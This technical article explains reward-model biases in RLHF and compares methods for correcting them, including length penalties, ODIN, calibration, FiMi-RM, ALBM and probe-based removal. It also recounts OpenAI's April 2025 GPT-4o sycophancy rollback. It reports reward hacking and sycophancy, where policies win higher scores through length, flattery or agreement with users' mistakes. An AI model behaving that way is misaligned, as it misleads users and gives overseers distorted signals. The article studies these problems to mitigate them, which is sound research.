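# Bias-agnostic and bias-specific correction of reward models in RLHF

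## Reward-model biases and the two ways of correcting them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People cannot rate every response the model produces during training, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. The language model, known as the policy, then learns to produce responses that get high scores.

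A reward model has a bias if it systematically scores responses higher or lower for an attribute that does not make them better, such as length or flattery. Training passes the bias on to the policy, which can raise its score by writing longer or more flattering answers that are no more useful. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can correct known biases one at a time or look for a method that also reduces biases nobody has identified.

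### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or further training on example answers. Developers then collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. These marks don't have to come from paid annotators. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used human labels for WebGPT (long answers to open questions), upvotes for technical questions from StackExchange, and synthetic pairs for RLCD, made by prompting a model for good and for unhelpful answers.

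The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of two responses to prompt x, then

P(A beats B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

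loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so preference data can determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt. The loss also contains no information about why the chosen response was preferred, which causes most of the problems with biases.

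In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. The objective is

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference policy, normally the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

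optimal policy(y | x) ∝ reference policy(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Because the reward is exponentiated, small differences in score can cause large differences in behavior. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still train different policies.

### How a reward model learns to reward length

Take 1,000 preference pairs in which one response is longer than the other, and suppose the longer one is better in 631 of them. That is the share Singhal's group found in RLCD; the shares in WebGPT and StackExchange were 55.7% and 59.6%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the reward model can do only one thing: give the longer response a bonus w. The average loss is then

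−0.631 log σ(w) − 0.369 log σ(−w).

With no bonus, the loss is 0.693, the value for a coin flip. Its minimum is 0.658, at σ(w) = 0.631, which gives w = log(0.631/0.369) ≈ 0.54. Training therefore produces a reward for length, even though every label in this example is correct and the procedure works as designed.

Suppose a new prompt has two equally good responses, one long and one short, and the reference policy is equally likely to write either. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long response by exp(5.4), a factor of more than 200. It therefore writes the long response over 99% of the time, compared with a tendency of 63% in the data.

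Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models often did only a little better than a length bonus, although a reward model processes the whole text and could in principle do much better. On WebGPT, always picking the longer response is right 55.7% of the time, and the trained reward model was right 61.5% of the time. Within sets of eight responses to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. PPO against this reward model raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230. Comparing responses of similar length showed that only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length.

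They also replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the SFT model in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the simulated judges may favor long answers, so neither percentage is a reliable measure of quality. Still, these limitations don't easily explain why the two results are so close.

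### Why length is also evidence

Longer answers are often better because they contain more information, so removing length from the reward altogether can also remove real differences in quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass, measured as conditional entropy, generally grows with length.

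Their experiments used GPT-4 as the judge, so they apply to reward models only by analogy, but they separate the two parts clearly. An answer pasted three times, which is longer but adds no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers to a prompt asking for comprehensive coverage beat the originals, which in turn beat concise versions.

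In the numerical example, we can't tell from the data how much of the 0.54 is due to information and how much to length alone, so a correction that removes everything associated with length removes both. Overcorrection, in which a correction discards useful information or reverses the bias, has already occurred in practice. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, where correct answers can be lengthened from an average of 171 words to 477 and stay correct. An older model based on DeBERTa gave the longer versions higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalized the longer versions and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

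### The other main biases

Format bias is much like length bias, but the reward model scores a response higher for Markdown features such as headings and lists. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around both biases. In one of its examples, a correct sentence on Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer false version scored 4.66.

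Sycophancy is a tendency to reward flattery or agreement with the user over accuracy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right unaided and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The scores then favored the user's mistake in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The usual explanation is that annotators like agreement, the reward model learns that preference, and policy training amplifies it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions can push many annotators in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree with each other will not reveal the problem. Replacing the annotators with an AI does not necessarily help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences that Google's Gemma model gave under guidance from a constitution, a written set of principles. Although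 the constitution discourages sycophancy, the fitted reward gave it a positive weight.

Confidence bias is a preference for direct statements over hedged ones, whether or not they are true. When Fein's team put "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. Answer-position bias is a sensitivity to where the correct option appears in a list, and moving that option produced deviations of 2 to 28%. Model-style bias is a tendency to reward or penalize text that resembles a particular language model's writing. The evidence for this bias is weaker, with correlations averaging about 0.1, though some pairings of a reward model with a language model reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

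### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is also the bias with the best-known failure in a deployed product, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

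The update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the case supports only the general claim that a flawed mix of reward signals contributed.

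Before launch, offline evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its own specification of how models should behave discouraged sycophancy. The bias was therefore known but unmeasured when OpenAI decided to launch, and a correction that requires measuring the bias first would have come too late.

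### Three degrees of generality

A bias-specific correction corrects a single bias. The simplest example is subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token. This penalty depends only on a response's length, so it cannot account for other biases such as flattery.

Developers can reuse a named-attribute method for many biases, provided they specify the attribute each time. The method from Fein's group, for example, compares the reward model's internal activations on responses with and without an attribute, then removes the direction that separates them. With different examples, the same procedure handles hedging instead of length. The method is "extensible to new biases", as described in the paper, but someone must first notice each bias and produce contrasting examples of it. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise criticizes existing editing methods in general for requiring the target bias to be specified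 in advance.

A bias-agnostic correction takes no attribute as input. One candidate is to average the scores of several separately trained reward models, in the hope that their errors differ and partly cancel. According to Fein's paper, however, such ensembles regularize the reward as a whole and cannot remove one specific spurious attribute.

Authors call both named-attribute and bias-agnostic methods "general", but the two claims need different evidence. A paper that corrects length, hedging and answer position with three separate sets of examples has shown that its procedure is reusable, but not that it can correct a fourth bias for which no one wrote examples. To support the bias-agnostic claim, researchers have to test the correction on a bias that they didn't use to build or tune it.

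### How researchers test a correction

The easiest test to run measures how often the reward model scores the better response higher on preference pairs with known answers. In RM-Bench, the same language model writes the right and the wrong response, and each comes in concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions. Comparisons are "easy" when the right response has the more elaborate style, "normal" when both have the same style, and "hard" when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024, the model with the best overall average scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones, and 46.6% on hard ones, where guessing gives 50%.

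The gap between easy and hard accuracy is more informative than hard accuracy alone. In Liu and colleagues' results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy among the top twenty models, at 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on the easy comparisons. This suggests that the model is biased against elaborate style rather than unbiased.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Researchers often use the benchmark to check that a correction has not damaged the reward model's general ability.

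Best-of-N selection comes closer to actual use. The policy generates N responses to each prompt, the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, and researchers grade the selected responses. Across 113 reward models, with N = 16, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results. But the policy does not change in this test, so a type of response that the reward model badly overrates may never appear among the 16 if the policy rarely generates it.

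Training a policy against the corrected reward model exposes such weaknesses but takes much more compute. Accuracy on pairs is a poor predictor of the results of this training. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies, as long as they matched the policy's training setup. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy often did far worse, regardless of their scores. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top models' scores and the results of RLHF. Malik's group concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

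Another language model often grades the trained policy, and it has a length bias of its own. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, a GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression to these verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both sides had written equally long answers. Telling the baseline model itself to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before this adjustment, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it.

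The adjustment corrects only for length, so the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists, still affect the result. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also warns that the estimate can be off if a model's answers hardly vary in length. A correction that makes every answer short could cause this.

Lamparth and colleagues sort all these tests by the responses they use. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench score a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. Length-controlled AlpacaEval grades what a trained policy writes, called the policy-induced distribution. A bias can disappear on the audit distribution but persist on the policy-induced one, or be replaced there by a different bias (bias substitution). None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported the measurements needed to rule this out.

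## Correcting length alone

Length is the easiest reward-model bias to correct because a program can measure it exactly, without a trained classifier or annotators' judgment. Researchers have tried penalizing each token, giving the reward model a separate output for length, subtracting the average score at each length, and fitting a curve to the bias. With any of these methods, they have to decide how much of the reward for length is bias and how much reflects better answers.

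### A penalty per token

With a per-token penalty,

corrected reward(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · L(y),

where L(y) is the number of tokens in the response and α is the price per token. The reward model stays as it is, and the policy trains on the corrected reward.

α is hard to choose. Singhal and colleagues used the standard deviation of the rewards. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object that the right α also depends on the covariance between reward and length. To bring the linear correlation to zero, α has to equal Cov(r, L)/Var(L), the slope of the straight line that best fits reward against length. This slope keeps changing because the policy's responses change during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues settled for a hand-tuned constant.

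A length penalty that suits one reward model may not suit another, because reward models score on different scales. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same penalty of 0.001 per character to 33 public reward models, so a response 1,000 characters longer than its rival loses one point relative to it. One point decides most comparisons if a model's scores lie close together, but hardly any if they are spread widely. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, improved notably. But the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.293 to 0.209, and the penalty left some models favoring shorter responses. When the paper used eight of the reward models to rank language models, the penalty worsened the rankings from one and did not improve those from another.

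The effect also depends on how much the responses differ in length. In RewardBench, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% in Huang's AlpacaEval data, so the same α removes more reward there.

Chen's team also tested whether tuning PPO could avoid the problem. Raising the KL coefficient β kept responses short but made them less likely to win comparisons. Limiting each policy update more strictly raised their win score by about 2.5 points. Capping the reward helped at some settings and hindered learning at others. They found no simple rule for combining these settings and turned to the reward model instead.

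### ODIN: a separate output for length

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer multiplies a vector of internal features by a row of weights to produce one number. ODIN has two such rows, called heads. The quality head produces a score r_Q and the length head a score r_L.

During training, the Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two heads together have to account for the preference labels. A second term in the loss pushes length into one head and out of the other:

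|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation, a measure of linear association, across a batch of responses. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no linear correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third term, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the two rows of weights toward being orthogonal, so that the heads draw on different directions in the features. Setting all the quality weights to zero would minimize these extra terms without teaching the quality head anything, and Chen and colleagues normalize the weights to prevent it. When training ends they discard the length head, and the policy trains on r_Q alone.

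ODIN was trained with the language model Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.451 to −0.03. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70.1% to 69.2%, a small loss given that the chosen response was longer in 66% of those pairs.

Accuracy still depends heavily on whether the chosen response is the longer one. It fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where the chosen response was longer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where it was shorter, which is still worse than guessing. That leaves a gap of 37 points, even though the correlation is almost zero. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality, and some may come from how ODIN measures the correlation. The loss computes it across the chosen responses in a batch and separately across the rejected ones, so it mostly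 compares answers to different prompts, whereas accuracy depends on two answers to the same prompt. Shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt equally doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so a reward model could lower the correlation by scoring all answers lower on prompts that attract long ones, while still scoring the longer of two answers higher.

The tests on trained policies are more persuasive. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best win score each method reached at a given average length, to allow for the GPT-4 judge's length bias. They used 300 open-ended prompts and two algorithms, PPO and the simpler ReMax. The ODIN policies always scored higher at average lengths of 210 tokens and above, although the baselines had more compute and could also use length penalties and reward caps. Eight students who compared answers of similar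 length also preferred ODIN's, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. Scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks barely changed.

### Calibration after training

Huang's method leaves the reward model untouched and corrects its scores afterwards. It assumes that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(L(y)).

To estimate b at a given length, the method averages the scores of responses of about that length. It then subtracts this average from each response's score.

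Suppose a short response scores 2.0 and responses of similar length average 1.5, while a long response scores 2.6 and responses of similar length average 2.4. Subtracting the average for each length gives calibrated scores of 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 for the short response and 2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2 for the long one, so the short response now ranks higher.

A plain average requires a decision about which lengths count as similar. A narrow band contains too few responses for a stable average, and a wide band mixes lengths at which the bias differs. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression, in a version known as LOWESS. For each response, it takes a set fraction of the data, normally the nearest third by length, and gives each neighbor the weight

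(1 − (d/d_max)³)³,

where d is the difference in length and d_max is the largest difference in the neighborhood. A neighbor halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67 and one at the edge gets zero. LOWESS fits a straight line to these weighted points and takes the value of the line at the length in question as the estimate. It then reduces the weight of responses that lie far from the fit, and repeats the fit three times. Together, the local lines trace a smooth curve, so the bias doesn't have to be proportional to length.

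The method needs enough responses at every length and a bias that changes gradually, which are both reasonable assumptions. It also assumes that responses of any two lengths are equally good on average, which is much harder to accept after Hu and colleagues' results on information mass. In the example, the long response scored 0.6 higher before calibration, and the two local averages differ by 0.9. The scores alone don't show how much of that difference is bias. If all of it is, calibration correctly reversed the order, but if more than 0.3 of it reflects better answers, the original order was correct.

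On RewardBench, Huang's team estimated the averages from the benchmark's own 5,970 responses, without using the labels. Calibration on top of a length penalty raised the scores of the 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, though four models got worse, by about one point at most. Calibration without the penalty reduced the average strength of the correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023. It also reversed few pairs for reward models that had little length bias, whereas the fixed penalty subtracts the same amount per character for every model.

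The team then used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models. After calibration, the rankings agreed better with length-controlled AlpacaEval and with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. The highest correlations were 0.975 with AlpacaEval and 0.951 with the August 2024 version of Chatbot Arena.

The policy-training experiments used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. Each of 60,000 instructions had five responses, and the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest-scoring one. Compared with the original rewards, calibrated rewards improved the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B. The plain length penalty was also a strong baseline. DPO suits calibration because all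 the scored responses exist before training starts. Under PPO or GRPO, the policy keeps producing new responses, so a developer would have to keep re-estimating the averages used for calibration.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to Markdown, replacing length with a count of headers, lists and bold strings in each response and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The average gain on RewardBench was 1.86 points with LOWESS and 1.81 with plain averages. Calibration therefore requires someone to name each attribute to correct and supply a rule for measuring it as a number in any response.

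### FiMi-RM: a learned curve

Linear correlation with length can miss a nonlinear bias. Suppose a reward model's scores rise with length up to 150 tokens and fall at the same rate after that. The correlation could be zero even though the reward model favors answers near 150 tokens, and ODIN's loss would not penalize that bias.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore learn the shape of the bias before removing it. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

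1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up a length bias.
2. They train a small second network to predict the reward from length alone. It converts the length into 32 features and passes them through a few layers to produce a predicted reward. Training maximizes the correlation between this prediction and the actual reward. The network has no access to the text, so it can only learn the part of the reward that length predicts.
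3. They continue training the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps, so the curve can follow the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve was nearly straight up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places sloped slightly downward. A constant per-token penalty that is large enough to cancel the bias among short responses therefore penalizes long ones too heavily.

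The training data came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless preference set, with 30,000 examples for the reward model and about 5,000 for testing. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, accuracy was as follows:

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.14% | 80.72% | 56.88% |
| Length penalty | 70.45% | 79.76% | 59.01% |
| ODIN | 70.08% | 78.61% | 59.50% |
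| FiMi-RM | 69.75% | 73.60% | 65.70% |

FiMi-RM narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pairs from about 24 points to 8, but overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. With Gemma2-9B, the gap shrank from 33 points to 3, and overall accuracy rose by almost a point.

Next, Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses. Qwen's length-controlled win rate against the SFT model's answers was 68.3% with the uncorrected reward model, 71.4% with ODIN and 72.6% with FiMi-RM. For DPO, they had each reward model relabel 8,000 existing pairs. FiMi-RM's labels raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% and cut the average answer from 254 tokens to 174. The results for Gemma were in the same direction. Zhao's group skipped PPO because it is resource-intensive and sensitive to settings, so these experiments do not test whether a policy optimized directly against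 the corrected reward model would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

The paper that models length bias with a trained network groups Huang's calibration with methods that assume a linear relation between length and reward. This understates what the calibration can do, because LOWESS fits straight lines only locally and can follow a curve. The paper also compares its method only with an uncorrected model, a length penalty and ODIN, not with calibration. The case for modeling the bias as a curve is good, but these results don't show whether a trained network does it better than LOWESS, a smoothed average that takes seconds to compute.

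### Overcorrection, and putting some length back

All of these methods can overcorrect for length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that how length should affect the reward depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" probably wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer, so a correction that treats both prompts alike will be wrong for at least one of them.

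They tested two existing corrections, ODIN and data balancing, on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B as the base model. Data balancing adjusts the training data so that, for any difference in length, the longer response is chosen as often as the shorter one. They called test pairs "length-neutral" if the chosen response was shorter and "length-sensitive" otherwise. The last row shows their own method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM).

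| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-neutral | Failures, length-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both older corrections greatly reduced failures on pairs where the shorter response was better. They also more than doubled failures on pairs where people had preferred the longer one, and overall accuracy fell by three to four points.

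ALBM keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt. This head produces a weight p(x), and the final reward is

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + p(x) · r_L(x, y).

When p(x) is close to zero, length has almost no influence on the reward, as in ODIN, but a longer answer gets a higher reward when p(x) is large. The length head therefore stays in use during policy training. The extra head makes scoring a response only 0.75% slower.

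To check that the weight adapts to the question, Bu and colleagues tested reward models on posts from several Reddit-style categories, such as cooking and legal advice. They measured accuracy once with the chosen response lengthened and the rejected one shortened, and once with the opposite change. The bigger the difference between the two accuracies, the more the reward model relies on length. ALBM's reliance on length followed the human pattern across categories more closely than ODIN's, which stayed low.

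How serious the failures in the table are depends on how far one trusts the labels. Bu and colleagues treat the losses on length-sensitive pairs as damage. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in their results and took it as a success, because a reward model that ranked purely by length would get every pair right where the chosen response was longer. Both readings have some merit. "Length-sensitive" here only means that the chosen response was not the shorter one, so the category includes prompts where length had nothing to do with the choice. Any correction that weakens a preference for length will tend to lose accuracy on length-sensitive pairs and gain it on the others. Overall accuracy doesn't settle which reading is right, because it measures agreement with annotators who may themselves have favored length for no good reason.

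Policy training gives somewhat more independent evidence. Bu and colleagues trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each with the policy from the uncorrected reward model, which wrote 261 tokens on average. The balanced-data policy averaged 125 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 198, and won 25% of comparisons while losing 45%. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and roughly broke even, with 28% wins and 31% losses, but on length-sensitive prompts it won 26% and lost 40%. ALBM's policy averaged 228 tokens, with 37% wins and 28% losses. If GPT-4o favors long answers, the comparison was unfair to the balanced-data and ODIN policies, so their losses are hard to interpret. That bias would not explain ALBM's result, since the uncorrected policy wrote longer answers than ALBM's.

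On Llama-3-8B, however, accuracy was lower with ALBM (63.3%) than without correction (64.5%), and the same was true on Vicuna-13B (62.9% against 63.3%). ALBM still beat ODIN by three to four points on both models, so it seems to do less harm than a uniform correction but not to reliably improve on leaving the reward model uncorrected.

The design is also limited because the prompt head learns from the same preference labels as everything else. If annotators overrate long answers to legal questions, the head will learn to reward length on those questions. Because training ties the length head to the number of tokens, that reward can go to padding as easily as to useful detail.

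### What a developer gains from a countable attribute

The clearest advantage of correcting length alone is that it usually takes little computation. A length penalty takes one multiplication and one subtraction per response. Huang's calibration processed 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on a single CPU, and a few hundred scored responses were enough for an improvement. ODIN adds one row of weights to a model with billions of them. Only FiMi-RM needs extra rounds of training.

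A developer can also test a correction directly by having the same language models answer normally, concisely and in as much detail as possible, then checking how much the reward model's win rates vary. Huang and colleagues did this for eight reward models, in addition to measuring the correlation with length. Their measure of variation was between 12% and 38% with a length penalty and between 9% and 12% with LOWESS calibration. Using several tests is safer because a single test can miss remaining bias. ODIN's correlation with length was near zero on OpenAssistant, but when Chen and colleagues split the pairs by length, they found that the correction was incomplete.

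Developers can also adjust the strength of the correction by multiplying the estimated bias by a constant, c. Huang and colleagues found that the effect changed smoothly with c. In the worked example, the long response's lead becomes 0.6 − 0.9c, so the order reverses only when c is above two-thirds. A developer who believes that half of the association between length and reward is legitimate can set c to 0.5, which keeps the original order.

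The same correction can have very different effects on different data, though. ODIN raised the failure rate on pairs with a longer chosen response from 13.2% to 17.6% on OpenAssistant, from 19.3% to 21.4% in Zhao's experiment with Qwen, and from 19.5% to 45.1% on WebGPT. Differences in base models and training settings probably explain some of this variation, but a developer who copied ODIN from one project to another could get anything from a slight adjustment to a severe overcorrection. Measuring length alone would also miss bias substitution, so researchers have since re-tested calibration and run a length penalty under GRPO.

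Most of these advantages depend on a program being able to count the attribute. Programs can count lists and bold text, as Huang's extension shows, but they cannot count hedging or flattery the way they count tokens. To correct for those, a developer has to specify the attribute by example, for instance by altering responses in the training data or by training a probe to find the attribute in the reward model's activations.

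## Removing named biases from a trained reward model with linear probes

A linear probe is a direction in the reward model's internal activations, learned from written examples of an attribute such as hedging or flattery. The further a response's activations lie along that direction, the more of the attribute the response has. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe to recognize sycophantic answers and subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward, as a length penalty subtracts a multiple of the token count. Fein and colleagues instead deleted the direction from the activations, and used the same procedure for length, hedging, stated confidence, answer position and agreement with the user.

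Three of the five reward models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training pipeline but start from different language models (Llama 8B, Qwen 8B and Qwen 0.6B). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also builds on Llama 8B. The fifth is the older DeBERTa model, by far the weakest. Most of the test questions come from four benchmarks with known answers: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options) and BigBench (a mixed collection).

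### From examples to a direction

Fein and colleagues take the reward model's final-layer activations at the last token as a vector, h. The score is normally r = w · h + b, where w is the last row of weights.

To find the direction for hedging, they take answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the same answers without those words. They average the vectors in each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

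p = (mean h with the attribute − mean h without it) / length of that difference.

This is a difference-of-means probe. It needs no training, and because both groups contain the same questions and answers, most differences unrelated to hedging cancel out. The correction then removes part or all of each new vector's component along p:

h_null = h − α(p · h)p.

At α = 1 the whole component disappears, which is called null-space projection. Putting h_null into the formula for the score gives

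corrected reward = r − α(p · h)(w · p).

Here p · h measures how much of the attribute a response has, and w · p is how much the reward changes per unit of that attribute. The correction removes a bonus when w · p is positive and a penalty when it is negative, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the bias raises or lowers the reward.

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, with w = (1, −2) and b = 0. They average (2.6, 2.3) for hedged answers and (1.1, 0.3) for direct ones. Dividing the difference, (1.5, 2.0), by its length, 2.5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Each unit of hedging therefore changes the reward by w · p = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 point.

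| Response | h | p · h | Original score | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (1.5, 0) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 2.4 | 2.85 |
| Correct, hedged | (3, 2) | 3.4 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Wrong, direct | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The wrong answer outscores the hedged correct one before the correction and still does at α = 0.5. At α = 1 the two correct answers tie, and at α = 1.5 the bias reverses, so hedging raises the score. The correction also widens the direct correct answer's lead over the wrong one, from 0.5 to 0.8 at α = 1. Neither of these answers hedges, but their vectors happen to differ slightly along p. This side effect helps here, but with other numbers it could erase a real difference in quality.

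Probes for different biases usually overlap, so removing several biases by subtracting each component separately would remove the shared part twice. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization prevents this by keeping the first probe p₁, replacing the second with p₂ − (p₁ · p₂)p₁, rescaling that to length 1, and continuing in the same way for any further probes. Fein and colleagues use α = 1 everywhere except in the test of stated confidence.

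### Length, and reward models that penalize it

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem and had the same model rewrite the correct one at two to three times the length. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the longer rewrite.

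| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins, before → after | Long correct answer wins, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

All four newer models, whose training data was curated against verbosity, lose accuracy when the correct answer is longer. AllenAI's model loses 25 points, and the correction reduces that gap to about 6 without hurting accuracy on concise answers. Skywork-Llama-8B barely changes. DeBERTa has the opposite bias, and its 83.7% accuracy came almost entirely from favoring longer answers, since it does no better than guessing once that preference is removed.

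These gaps may slightly overstate the overcorrection, because an 8-billion-parameter model that has to pad a solution can add clumsy or mistaken steps, which a reward model should score lower.

On the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, the same mathematics probe lowered DeBERTa's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. For AllenAI's model, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues expected an increase, since the probe is undoing a penalty on long answers. But the correlation was already positive before the correction, so judged by this correlation alone, the model would seem to favor long answers and the probe would seem to have strengthened that bias. The model can penalize padding in arithmetic and still favor length in general conversation, and a probe built from arithmetic captures only the penalty.

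### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues start from the premise that a reward model should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. Before correction, the reward models preferred the direct version almost regardless of whether it was right. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly in only 2.4% of cases.

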